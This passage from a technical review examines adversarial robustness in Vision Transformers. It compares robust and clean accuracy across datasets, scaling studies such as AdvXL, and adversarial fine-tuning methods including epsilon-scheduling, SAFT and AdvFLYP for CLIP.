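| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M generated images | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 94.0* | 82.5 | 44.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-S/16 | 22M | ImageNet pretraining | 4/255 | AutoAttack | – | 72.9 | 36.0 |
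| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86M | ImageNet pretraining | 4/255 | AutoAttack | – | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 26M | None | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 80.4 | 72.3 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-L12 | – | None | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 82.7 | 73.8 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 86M | None | 4/255 | 20-step PGD | – | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 303M | None | 4/255 | 20-step PGD | – | 74.8 | 54.7 |
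| ImageNet | ViT-H/14 | 632M | 1.3B web images | 4/255 | AutoAttack | – | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14 | 1,013M | 1.3B web images | 4/255 | AutoAttack | – | 83.9 | 71.0 |

Only the XCiT rows compare a defended model with an undefended one from the same group.

### One method on three datasets

Lee and colleagues' ViT-B/16 scores 19.6 points lower in clean accuracy and 20.8 points lower in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Its boundary error is similar on both, at 34.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 35.7 on CIFAR-100, so higher natural error accounts for nearly all of the drop in robust accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues' undefended ViT-B/16 loses only 6.1 points of clean accuracy between the same two datasets. If the starred figures are a fair guide, the defence therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on CIFAR-100.

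The same model scores higher on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, even though Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes. The perturbation budget is half as large on Tiny-ImageNet, which helps. Pretraining probably helps more, because the model was first trained on ImageNet, which includes these classes and perhaps many of the same photographs. These rows therefore don't show that Tiny-ImageNet is easy for a robust ViT.

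Pretraining also complicates the comparison with CNNs. Under TRADES, Lee and colleagues' largest CNN, WRN-70-10, beats ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, with 87.7% clean and 53.3% robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-70-10 is well behind ViT-B/16, with 65.7% clean and 31.4% robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues mention ImageNet weights only for the Transformers, so the ViT's lead on Tiny-ImageNet may come from pretraining.

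ViT-B was more robust than ViT-S on all three datasets, with robust accuracy higher by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 6.2 points higher on CIFAR-100 but only 0.3 points higher on the other two, a difference too small to interpret. On Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/16 also scored 0.3 points higher under AutoAttack (39.4%) than under APGD alone (39.1%), which could not happen if both attacks used the same images and settings.

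A ViT-B/16 can also achieve better results than these with the same data. Lee and colleagues' own method, adversarial double machine learning (ADML), continues training from a model that is already robust. It selects the attacked images that the model still gets wrong and multiplies the loss on each by $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to its wrong answer. The weight is 1.5 when $p$ is 0.4 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9, so images only just across the decision boundary count most. It also trains on the unattacked versions of the same images.

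Adding ADML to TRADES raised ViT-B/16 to 88.9% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and to 79.4% and 47.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. Both measures improved by at least 3.5 points without a larger model or more images.

### Millions of generated images

ViTs usually need a lot of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the share of generated images in one model's training data. Their ViT-B/2 uses patches two pixels wide, which turns a CIFAR image into 256 tokens. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with each mixture and measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD.

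| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 20.3% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 22.0% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 20.6% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% | 20.9% |

When 90% of the training images are generated, clean and robust accuracy are both about 17 points higher than with none. The boundary error is almost the same, so the model classifies more test images correctly both with and without an attack. Model size and training length did not change, so this is the clearest evidence here that a shortage of training images causes much of the accuracy loss in ViTs.

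The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Training only on real images repeats each one about 1,000 times, and Wu and colleagues tested the final version of each model instead of an earlier, more robust one. Gopal and colleagues' ViT-B reached 86.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generated images, so the extra data would account for roughly eight points.

More images also changed the effect of the TRADES weight. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on real images only, lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy when they raised the weight from 2 to 5. For ViT-B/2 with 50 million generated images, the results after 2,000 epochs were:

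| TRADES weight | Clean | AutoAttack | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 23.99% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 23.04% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 23.01% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 22.41% |
| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 22.38% |

Above a weight of 3, clean and robust accuracy both fall. The boundary error still shrinks slightly, but the natural error grows by more. Some trade-off must reappear at weights close to zero, where TRADES becomes ordinary training, but Wu and colleagues did not test weights below 2.

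Wu and colleagues claim in their title that ViTs beat WideResNets, the family of CNNs that had long led the CIFAR rankings. With equal training, the margin is small. A WRN-70-16 trained on the same number of generated images for 2,000 epochs reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, against 94.35% and 71.31% for ViT-B/2. However, ViT-B/2 has a third of the parameters and needs a little over half the arithmetic per image. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the optimiser they used, Lion, explained the result. Lion hardly changed the accuracy of a smaller WideResNet, but ViT-B/2 trained badly without it.

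ViT-L/2, the best model in the study, reached about 75% robust accuracy, but most of its lead over WRN-70-16 comes from training for 10,000 epochs, five times as many. The WideResNet in the main table is a fairer comparison because Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million samples, about the same number as were used for ViT-L/2. ViT-L/2 beats that model by 2.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points of robust accuracy, with fewer distinct training images.

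RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Training on generated images has helped its leading CIFAR-10 entries for several years. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) examines whether a close resemblance between these images and the test set gives such entries a hidden information advantage. If it does, the gains on CIFAR-10 would overstate how much the same method could help on images unlike those in the benchmark.

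### Two stages of training on a billion images

ImageNet models need larger images, so adversarial training on a web-scale dataset takes a great deal of compute. To reduce it, AdvXL does most of the training in a first stage that uses images 112 pixels a side and a single-step attack. With 16-pixel patches, each of these smaller images becomes 49 tokens instead of 196. A much shorter second stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack.

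Wang and colleagues tested these choices on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, with 20-step PGD as the attack:

| First stage | Second stage | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size images, one-step attack | Full-size, three steps | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 112-pixel images, one step | Full-size, three steps | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 112-pixel images, three steps | Full-size, three steps | 71.8% | 52.5% |
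| 112-pixel images, one step | Full-size, one step | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 112-pixel images, one step | None | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Using smaller images cut computation by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Randomly dropping 75% of the patches saved about as much computation but gave far worse results, with 67.3% clean accuracy and 46.5% robust accuracy. A stronger attack in the first stage of training did not increase robustness. In the second stage, increasing the number of attack steps from one to three lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points. The attack used at the end of training evidently affects the balance between the two accuracies more than the attack used at the start.

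Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL needs another loss. It uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to turn each caption into a vector. If $h^I_i$ is the ViT's vector for image $i$ and $h^T_i$ is the vector for its caption, both scaled to length one, the loss for that image is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h^I_i \cdot h^T_j/\tau)},$$

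where $j$ runs over all captions in the batch and $\tau$ is a learned constant. AdvXL averages this with the same expression for matching captions to images. The loss is small when an image's vector points in the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the others. The attack perturbs the image to make the loss as large as possible, and training updates the ViT while the text encoder stays frozen.

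Wang and colleagues used this method while increasing the model size, dataset size and training length. The next table again uses 20-step PGD. "Samples" is the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Training data | Samples | Clean | Robust | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256M | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
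| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256M | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256M | 76.5% | 54.9% | 21.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21k | 256M | 75.8% | 56.1% | 19.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21k | 789M | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | + ImageNet-21k | 789M | 79.0% | 60.5% | 18.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | + LAION-400M | 2.56B | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | + DataComp-1B | 5.12B | 83.3% | 68.2% | 15.1% |

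ImageNet-21k has about 13 million labelled images, LAION-400M has 400 million captioned images, and DataComp-1B has about 1.3 billion. Clean accuracy rises by 10.3 points and robust accuracy by 15.7 points from the first row to the last.

After a short final stage on 336-pixel images, ViT-H/14 reached 83.9% clean and 69.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. ViT-g/14 reached the same clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, for 60% more computation. The AutoAttack test used 5,000 images, so the difference between them amounts to about 60 images. (Wang and colleagues list 304 million parameters for ViT-H/14, but that is the usual size of a ViT-L, and the main table gives the standard figure.)

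The best reported robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 has risen quickly. In 2022, Mo and colleagues described a Swin-B with 38.6% as the new best. Wang and colleagues' ViT-g later reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for a Swin-L, the strongest earlier model in their comparison. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, then used generated images and reported 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, only half a point more than ViT-g if their budget was also 4/255. During training, the loss began to oscillate and the model to overfit, and they had to change the training strategy to limit this.

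### How much comes from size and how much from data

Enlarging a ViT without changing its training data usually raises both clean and robust accuracy slightly. On ImageNet, going from ViT-B to ViT-L added 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 of robust accuracy, although ViT-H also used smaller patches and a stronger attack in the first stage. With ImageNet-21k and longer training, the same step added 1.8 and 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more data before they can use their extra capacity for robustness.

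More varied data helped by itself. ViT-L gained 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy when Wang and colleagues added ImageNet-21k but kept the number of samples the same. Tripling the number of samples added another 1.4 and 2.2 points. The largest jump in the table, from LAION-400M to DataComp-1B, does not isolate the effect of size, because the model, the data and the training time all changed.

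Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are similar, and they allow a comparison at roughly equal computation. At 2,000 epochs, replacing ViT-B/2 with ViT-L/2 raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9, but each training step took a little over three times as long. Training ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead, which required roughly the same computation, raised them by 0.6 and 1.2 points. Training the smaller model for longer was therefore at least as good a use of computation as training the larger one.

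Bartoldson and colleagues worked out this balance systematically for WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. Better generated images lower $E$, and in the full formula $B$ also depends on their quality. The loss on the left is the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, so it combines clean and robust performance.

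If the generated images are good, the formula implies that the best model size and number of images both grow roughly with the square root of the computation. By this measure, the earlier record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger model, with almost unchanged clean accuracy. Slightly better generated images may explain part of the gain. Comparing the two models by size alone would misleadingly suggest that size reduces robustness.

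A theoretical result points more strongly to the importance of model size. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) describes it as showing that a model needs at least $nd$ parameters to smoothly fit $n$ training examples of $d$ values each. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million parameters, more than a ViT-B has. Adding 50 million generated images raises the minimum to over 150 billion, yet those images made Wu and colleagues' 85-million-parameter ViT much more robust. The theorem concerns how smoothly a model can fit its training data, and evidently does not predict how well a ViT will do on new images.

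The comparison between architectures also depends on scale. When trained with AdvXL on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, reached 73.9% clean and 54.2% robust accuracy, slightly more than ViT-B. With LAION-400M added, ViT-L reached 80.5% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy, compared with 77.9% and 58.5% for ConvNeXt-L. The ViT may make better use of more data, but it is also about 50% larger than ConvNeXt-L.

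*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a much wider range, with 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It reports that data quality and curation influence robustness more than scale alone. However, its results cannot be compared with those above because its six kinds of black-box perturbation, including random changes and geometric masks, do not follow the model's gradients towards the nearest decision boundary.

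### The gap to an undefended model

On CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between robust and undefended models has shrunk. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 has 95.8% clean accuracy, so an undefended model could be at most 4.2 points better. Lee and colleagues' ViT-B/16, trained without generated images, is 13.6 points below its undefended counterpart. The patch sizes and recipes differ, and Lee and colleagues enlarged every image to 224 pixels a side, which may have given the attacker more values to change. These differences seem unlikely to explain why the gap is at least nine points smaller for Wu and colleagues' model.

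A larger gap in clean accuracy remains on CIFAR-100, where ViT-L/2 is still about 11.5 points below Mahmood and colleagues' undefended ViT-L/16. Generated images would probably also help an undefended model trained from scratch, and CIFAR-100 leaves enough room for improvement for that to matter.

Larger models did not consistently lose more or less clean accuracy than smaller ones. On ImageNet, the largest of Debenedetti and colleagues' three XCiT models lost the most. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 both lost about 5 points when the training attack stopped soon after crossing the decision boundary. With the full attack, ViT-B/16 lost 25.6 points and ViT-L/16 lost 13.8. Greater size may protect clean accuracy mainly when the training attack is stronger, but two models are weak evidence for that.

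It is unknown how much clean accuracy AdvXL loses through adversarial training, because Wang and colleagues did not train an undefended ViT-g on the same data. Such a model might well be several points more accurate on clean images. AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9% is higher than the 82.7% of the undefended XCiT-L12, but XCiT-L12 was not trained on a billion web images. The results show that scale raises both clean and robust accuracy, but not whether it reduces the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness.

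Lechner and colleagues asked whether such improvements are enough for robots. They trained 456 models for driving, navigation and gesture recognition, trying larger networks, a ViT, smoother activation functions and newer forms of adversarial training. In the driving task, the network steered a simulated car from camera images, so an early mistake affected every later image. The researchers counted how many times the car left the road.

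A larger CNN and the ViT coped better with strong adversarial training than the baseline CNN did. The ViT had 2.0 million parameters and the baseline 0.44 million, so the ViT's advantage may come partly from its size. With the largest training budgets, no model drove safely. None of the adversarially trained models could handle autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data. Across the three tasks, combining a larger network, a ViT and better adversarial training narrowed the gap most, but Lechner and colleagues estimate that the harm to ordinary performance still outweighed the benefits about tenfold. Their 2022 study used very small ViTs and much less data than AdvXL did.

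### Attacked images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Approaching that limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and applies to WideResNets, so a better architecture could approach the limit sooner. Wu and colleagues' ViT is already slightly ahead of the best WideResNet.

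To find out what sets the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

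In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Most of the people and the network then assigned the image to the same wrong class, such as a bird where the original showed a horse. The other 61% no longer showed anything clearly. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the limit in the formula. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

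The study is small, and its authors did the labelling. Judging by the figures, they misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some were unclear to begin with. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8/255 may be easier to overlook in a larger photograph.

Even so, the result weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that an accurate and robust classifier must exist because people still recognise the attacked images. People apparently fail to recognise a few per cent of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that attacks during training produce invalid images. A network trained to label such an image a horse, although it now looks like a bird, may learn to misclassify some ordinary birds, and no amount of extra data or model size would correct that.

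## Fine-tuning a pretrained Vision Transformer for robustness

Few groups can afford to train a ViT adversarially on a billion images. Most start from a public model pretrained on clean images, replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and continue training on a smaller dataset. Adversarial fine-tuning is the same procedure with attacked images. It usually adds robustness but lowers clean accuracy, even though the starting model already has features that separate clean images well. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), a ViT-B fell from 96.3% to 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255, but gained 41.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

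### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Even fine-tuning on clean images changes how robust a ViT is. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., ICCV 2025) tracks this change step by step in a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The study covers 231 models, seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets. It uses five of the datasets for about 2,100 tests against attacks, and the sixth for tests on unattacked images in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches. None of the models had a defence, and the attack was 15-step PGD with a budget of only 1/255.

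The methods differ in which parameters they train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, and linear probing trains only the last layer. BitFit trains the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA adds a product of two small matrices to each attention matrix. Adapters are small layers added to the network, and Compacter is a more compressed version of them. (IA)³ learns factors that scale the model's internal activations.

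On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, several fine-tuning methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. At least part of the rise is expected, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which starts low when the new last layer has random weights. The fall means that the decision boundary moved closer to images that the model had learned to classify. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to features in the new dataset that are predictive but not robust.

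The methods were compared by the area under a curve of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The curve was drawn through the saved versions of a model that no other version beat on both measures. A larger area means a better trade-off, but areas can only be compared within the same dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
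| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones, but the table supports the first recommendation much better than the second. BitFit is far ahead on both CIFAR datasets, at least 75% above the average of the seven methods. On each of the other three datasets, Compacter leads BitFit by only 0.01. (The paper's abstract reports Compacter as 57.5% above the average on Caltech256, but the areas give 24% there and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs.) Updates around the attention layers don't help in general either, since LoRA and adapters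 have the two smallest areas on Caltech256.

The study also offers a theoretical reason why full fine-tuning should hurt robustness, based on Tsipras and colleagues' model with many weak features. In this model, fine-tuning doubles the weight on $k$ of the $d$ weak features, and Li and colleagues calculate that 99% accuracy then requires a feature strength of only $\eta \ge 2.33/\sqrt{k+d}$. Updating more weights would thus let the classifier rely on weaker, more fragile features. But this argument doesn't support the measurements, because the calculation treats the noise in the doubled features as independent noise. If $k = d$, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, so the requirement should stay at $2.33/\sqrt{d}$.

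Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce robustness to natural changes in the images. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that, after ordinary fine-tuning, some models pretrained on the largest datasets were less robust to such changes than models pretrained on smaller ones.

### A fixed budget delays learning

Adversarial fine-tuning has to teach the model a new task and make it robust at the same time, which can greatly reduce clean accuracy. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-Base and a Swin Transformer on five small datasets with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy could be 14% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, and at 4/255 it was at least 10% lower in every case. Sometimes clean accuracy ended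 below 5%, which means pretraining had hardly helped.

Ordinary fine-tuning raises accuracy from the first epoch, because the new last layer only has to learn to use existing features. Under attack, those features change too much to be reliable. The adversarial loss therefore starts high and pushes the whole network away from its pretrained weights until its features respond less to perturbations, and perhaps less to the image as well. Ngnawé and colleagues' loss curves fit this account. With a fixed budget, the clean and adversarial losses stayed nearly equal for about 20 epochs and were hard to reduce.

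The delay is the number of epochs before clean accuracy on held-out images passes 5%. With perturbations of up to 4/255, it was about 10 of the 50 training epochs on Caltech256, 25 on Stanford Cars and over 30 on FGVC-Aircraft, which contains similar aircraft models. The correlation between the delay and the loss of accuracy was above 90%. That doesn't prove that the delay causes the loss, because a hard task could cause both.

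Epsilon-scheduling, their remedy, changes the budget during fine-tuning. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the target budget, the budget in epoch $t$ is $\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, with

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t \ge T_2. \end{cases}$$

With their settings of $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$ and a target of 8/255, the model trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs. The budget then rises to about 2.6/255 by epoch 20 and reaches 8/255 at epoch 37. The budget warm-up that Debenedetti and colleagues used is the special case $T_1 = 0$.

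The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step APGD, for ViT-Base in per cent.

| Dataset | 4/255, fixed | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, fixed | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 68.1 / 41.6 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 45.0 / 19.5 | 72.9 / 26.9 |
| Stanford Dogs | 56.4 / 20.0 | 70.7 / 15.7 | 8.6 / 2.9 | 56.9 / 5.8 |
| CUB-200 | 42.8 / 15.1 | 73.4 / 23.6 | 17.4 / 2.8 | 64.7 / 9.8 |
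| Stanford Cars | 12.7 / 4.9 | 73.4 / 19.1 | 3.6 / 2.0 | 68.1 / 9.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 6.4 / 2.8 | 58.6 / 13.2 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 57.0 / 6.7 |

On Cars and Aircraft, the schedule fixes training runs that had practically failed. On Caltech256 at 4/255, it adds over ten points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, but on Stanford Dogs at 4/255, it raises one accuracy only by lowering the other. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stays below 10% on four of the five datasets, so a model with decent clean accuracy may still offer little protection.

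The pretrained weights evidently contained useful information that was worth preserving. With a fixed budget of 4/255, CLIP's ViT image encoder did worse than the ordinary ViT and reached 4.9% clean accuracy on Cars. With the schedule, it reached 86.7% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, far above the ordinary ViT. Singh and colleagues' models had avoided the problem because they had no new task to learn.

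Increasing the budget slowly matters as much as starting with clean images. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from clean images to the full budget, accuracy collapsed and usually did not recover. Drawing a random budget for each epoch also failed on harder datasets, because it introduced large budgets too early. Increasing the budget steadily throughout training worked nearly as well as the main schedule.

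Starting from a robust model still helps more than using a good schedule. On Caltech256 at 4/255, an adversarially pretrained ViT fine-tuned with a fixed budget reached 78.7% clean and 57.7% robust accuracy. With the schedule, the non-robust ViT reached the same clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 16 points lower.

Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge models by expected robustness, the average of their robust accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

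$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\, d\varepsilon = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(\rho, \varepsilon_g)]}{\varepsilon_g}.$$

The right-hand side follows if $\rho$ is an image's margin, set to zero when the image is misclassified. The measure therefore increases with margin only up to the target budget. The schedule improved the measure in all 60 comparisons that started from non-robust models, including Stanford Dogs at 4/255, where it rose from 36.9% to 41.6%. But the average weights weak and strong attacks equally, so someone who expects the strongest attack should still prefer the fixed budget in the Stanford Dogs case.

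### Training a few per cent of the weights

If clean accuracy falls because the weights move too far from their pretrained values, freezing most of them should protect it. Wang and colleagues' sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT) provides a test. It first runs one epoch of adversarial training and records the average size of the loss gradient for each weight:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right].$$

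It then selects the 5% of weights in the attention and MLP matrices with the largest $s_i$, which is 3.6% of all the parameters in a ViT-B. Adversarial fine-tuning changes only these. (SAFER, by contrast, picks whole layers.)

The next table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in per cent. No starting model had any robust accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Clean, before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAFT |
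|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 96.3 | 85.0 / 41.2 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 82.6 / 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 94.5 | 83.1 / 40.5 | 75.6 / 35.0 | 78.1 / 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-B | 87.3 | 72.0 / 35.9 | 67.3 / 29.9 | 67.4 / 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 86.1 | 64.1 / 22.6 | 60.8 / 19.8 | 62.6 / 21.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.9 | 58.8 / 14.9 | 55.5 / 4.9 | 54.4 / 14.3 |

SAFT keeps most of the robustness of full fine-tuning, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 5 points lower in every row. Freezing over 95% of the weights therefore did not protect clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the frozen weights leave the model less freedom to fit clean images. With TRADES as the training loss on CIFAR-10, however, SAFT had slightly higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning (87.0% against 86.2%) and slightly lower robust accuracy (41.0% against 41.4%).

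SAFT's small robustness lead in the first row also depends on a weak baseline. With Mo and colleagues' standard recipe, a ViT-B reached 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, about eight points more than either method here.

The choice of weights matters. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 52.3% clean accuracy and 11.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 82.6% and 44.4% for SAFT. Choosing weights by their gradients on clean images gave 54.3% and 25.4%. In a fully fine-tuned model, setting the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero cut PGD accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights support ordinary classification too. After ten epochs of SAFT or full fine-tuning, only about half of the originally selected weights would still be selected.

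SAFT reduced peak memory only modestly, from 6.6 to 5.6 GiB on a ViT-B, and took as long as full fine-tuning because each step still computes every gradient.

### Three training targets for CLIP

CLIP can classify images without a new last layer. It turns the image into a vector, does the same for a sentence describing each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. One fine-tuned image encoder can therefore classify images from many datasets, and its clean accuracy on datasets it never trained on shows how much it has kept of what it learned in pretraining.

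In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to fine-tune CLIP's ViT-B/32 adversarially, including their own, AdvFLYP. All the methods keep the text encoder frozen and differ mainly in what they train the model to match the attacked image with.

TeCoA uses ImageNet labels. The attack pushes the image's vector away from the sentence for its class, and training pulls it back. FARE needs no labels because its attack moves the image's vector as far as possible from the clean image's vector, and training reduces that distance. AdvFLYP trains on CLIP's original task, matching each attacked image with its own caption. It uses the same contrastive loss as AdvXL and a million image-caption pairs from the web. A fuller version adds one penalty for changes in the image vectors and another for changes in the matching probabilities.

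Xing and colleagues trained every model with a two-step attack at 1/255 and averaged the results over 14 other datasets:

| Method | Target for the attacked image | Clean | Loss from CLIP | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | – | 62.0% | – | 0.1% |
| FARE | Vector of the clean image | 59.5% | 2.6 points | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | Sentence for its class | 51.4% | 10.7 points | 32.2% |
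| AdvFLYP | Its own caption | 54.3% | 7.8 points | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | Its own caption | 55.8% | 6.2 points | 37.7% |

FARE loses the least clean accuracy, plausibly because its target keeps the image vectors close to their pretrained values, but it also gains the least robustness. AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on both measures, partly because of its loss and partly because of its data. When Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss to train on ImageNet images with generated captions, robustness improved over the earlier methods, but by less than with web images.

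The penalties give the most direct evidence that fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by shifting the features. Adding only the penalty on image vectors raised AdvFLYP's clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy unchanged at about 35%. Adding only the penalty on probabilities raised robust accuracy to 37.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The penalty on vectors combines two distances, one from the original CLIP and one between the attacked and clean images in the current model, so the experiment doesn't show which of them accounts for the gain in clean accuracy.

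Testing only on the fine-tuning dataset can miss a loss of clean accuracy on other images. Fine-tuning with PMG-AFT, which adds a penalty to TeCoA, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.8% to 61.7%. But it lowered it from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs of ImageNet classes.

All these robust accuracies were measured at a very small perturbation budget. At 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 2.5% for TeCoA and 4.2% for AdvFLYP. PGD can also overestimate robustness here, as it did elsewhere. TGA-ZSR, which guides attention with text, scored 37.9% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 but 0.07% under AutoAttack.

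### Where robustness sits in CLIP

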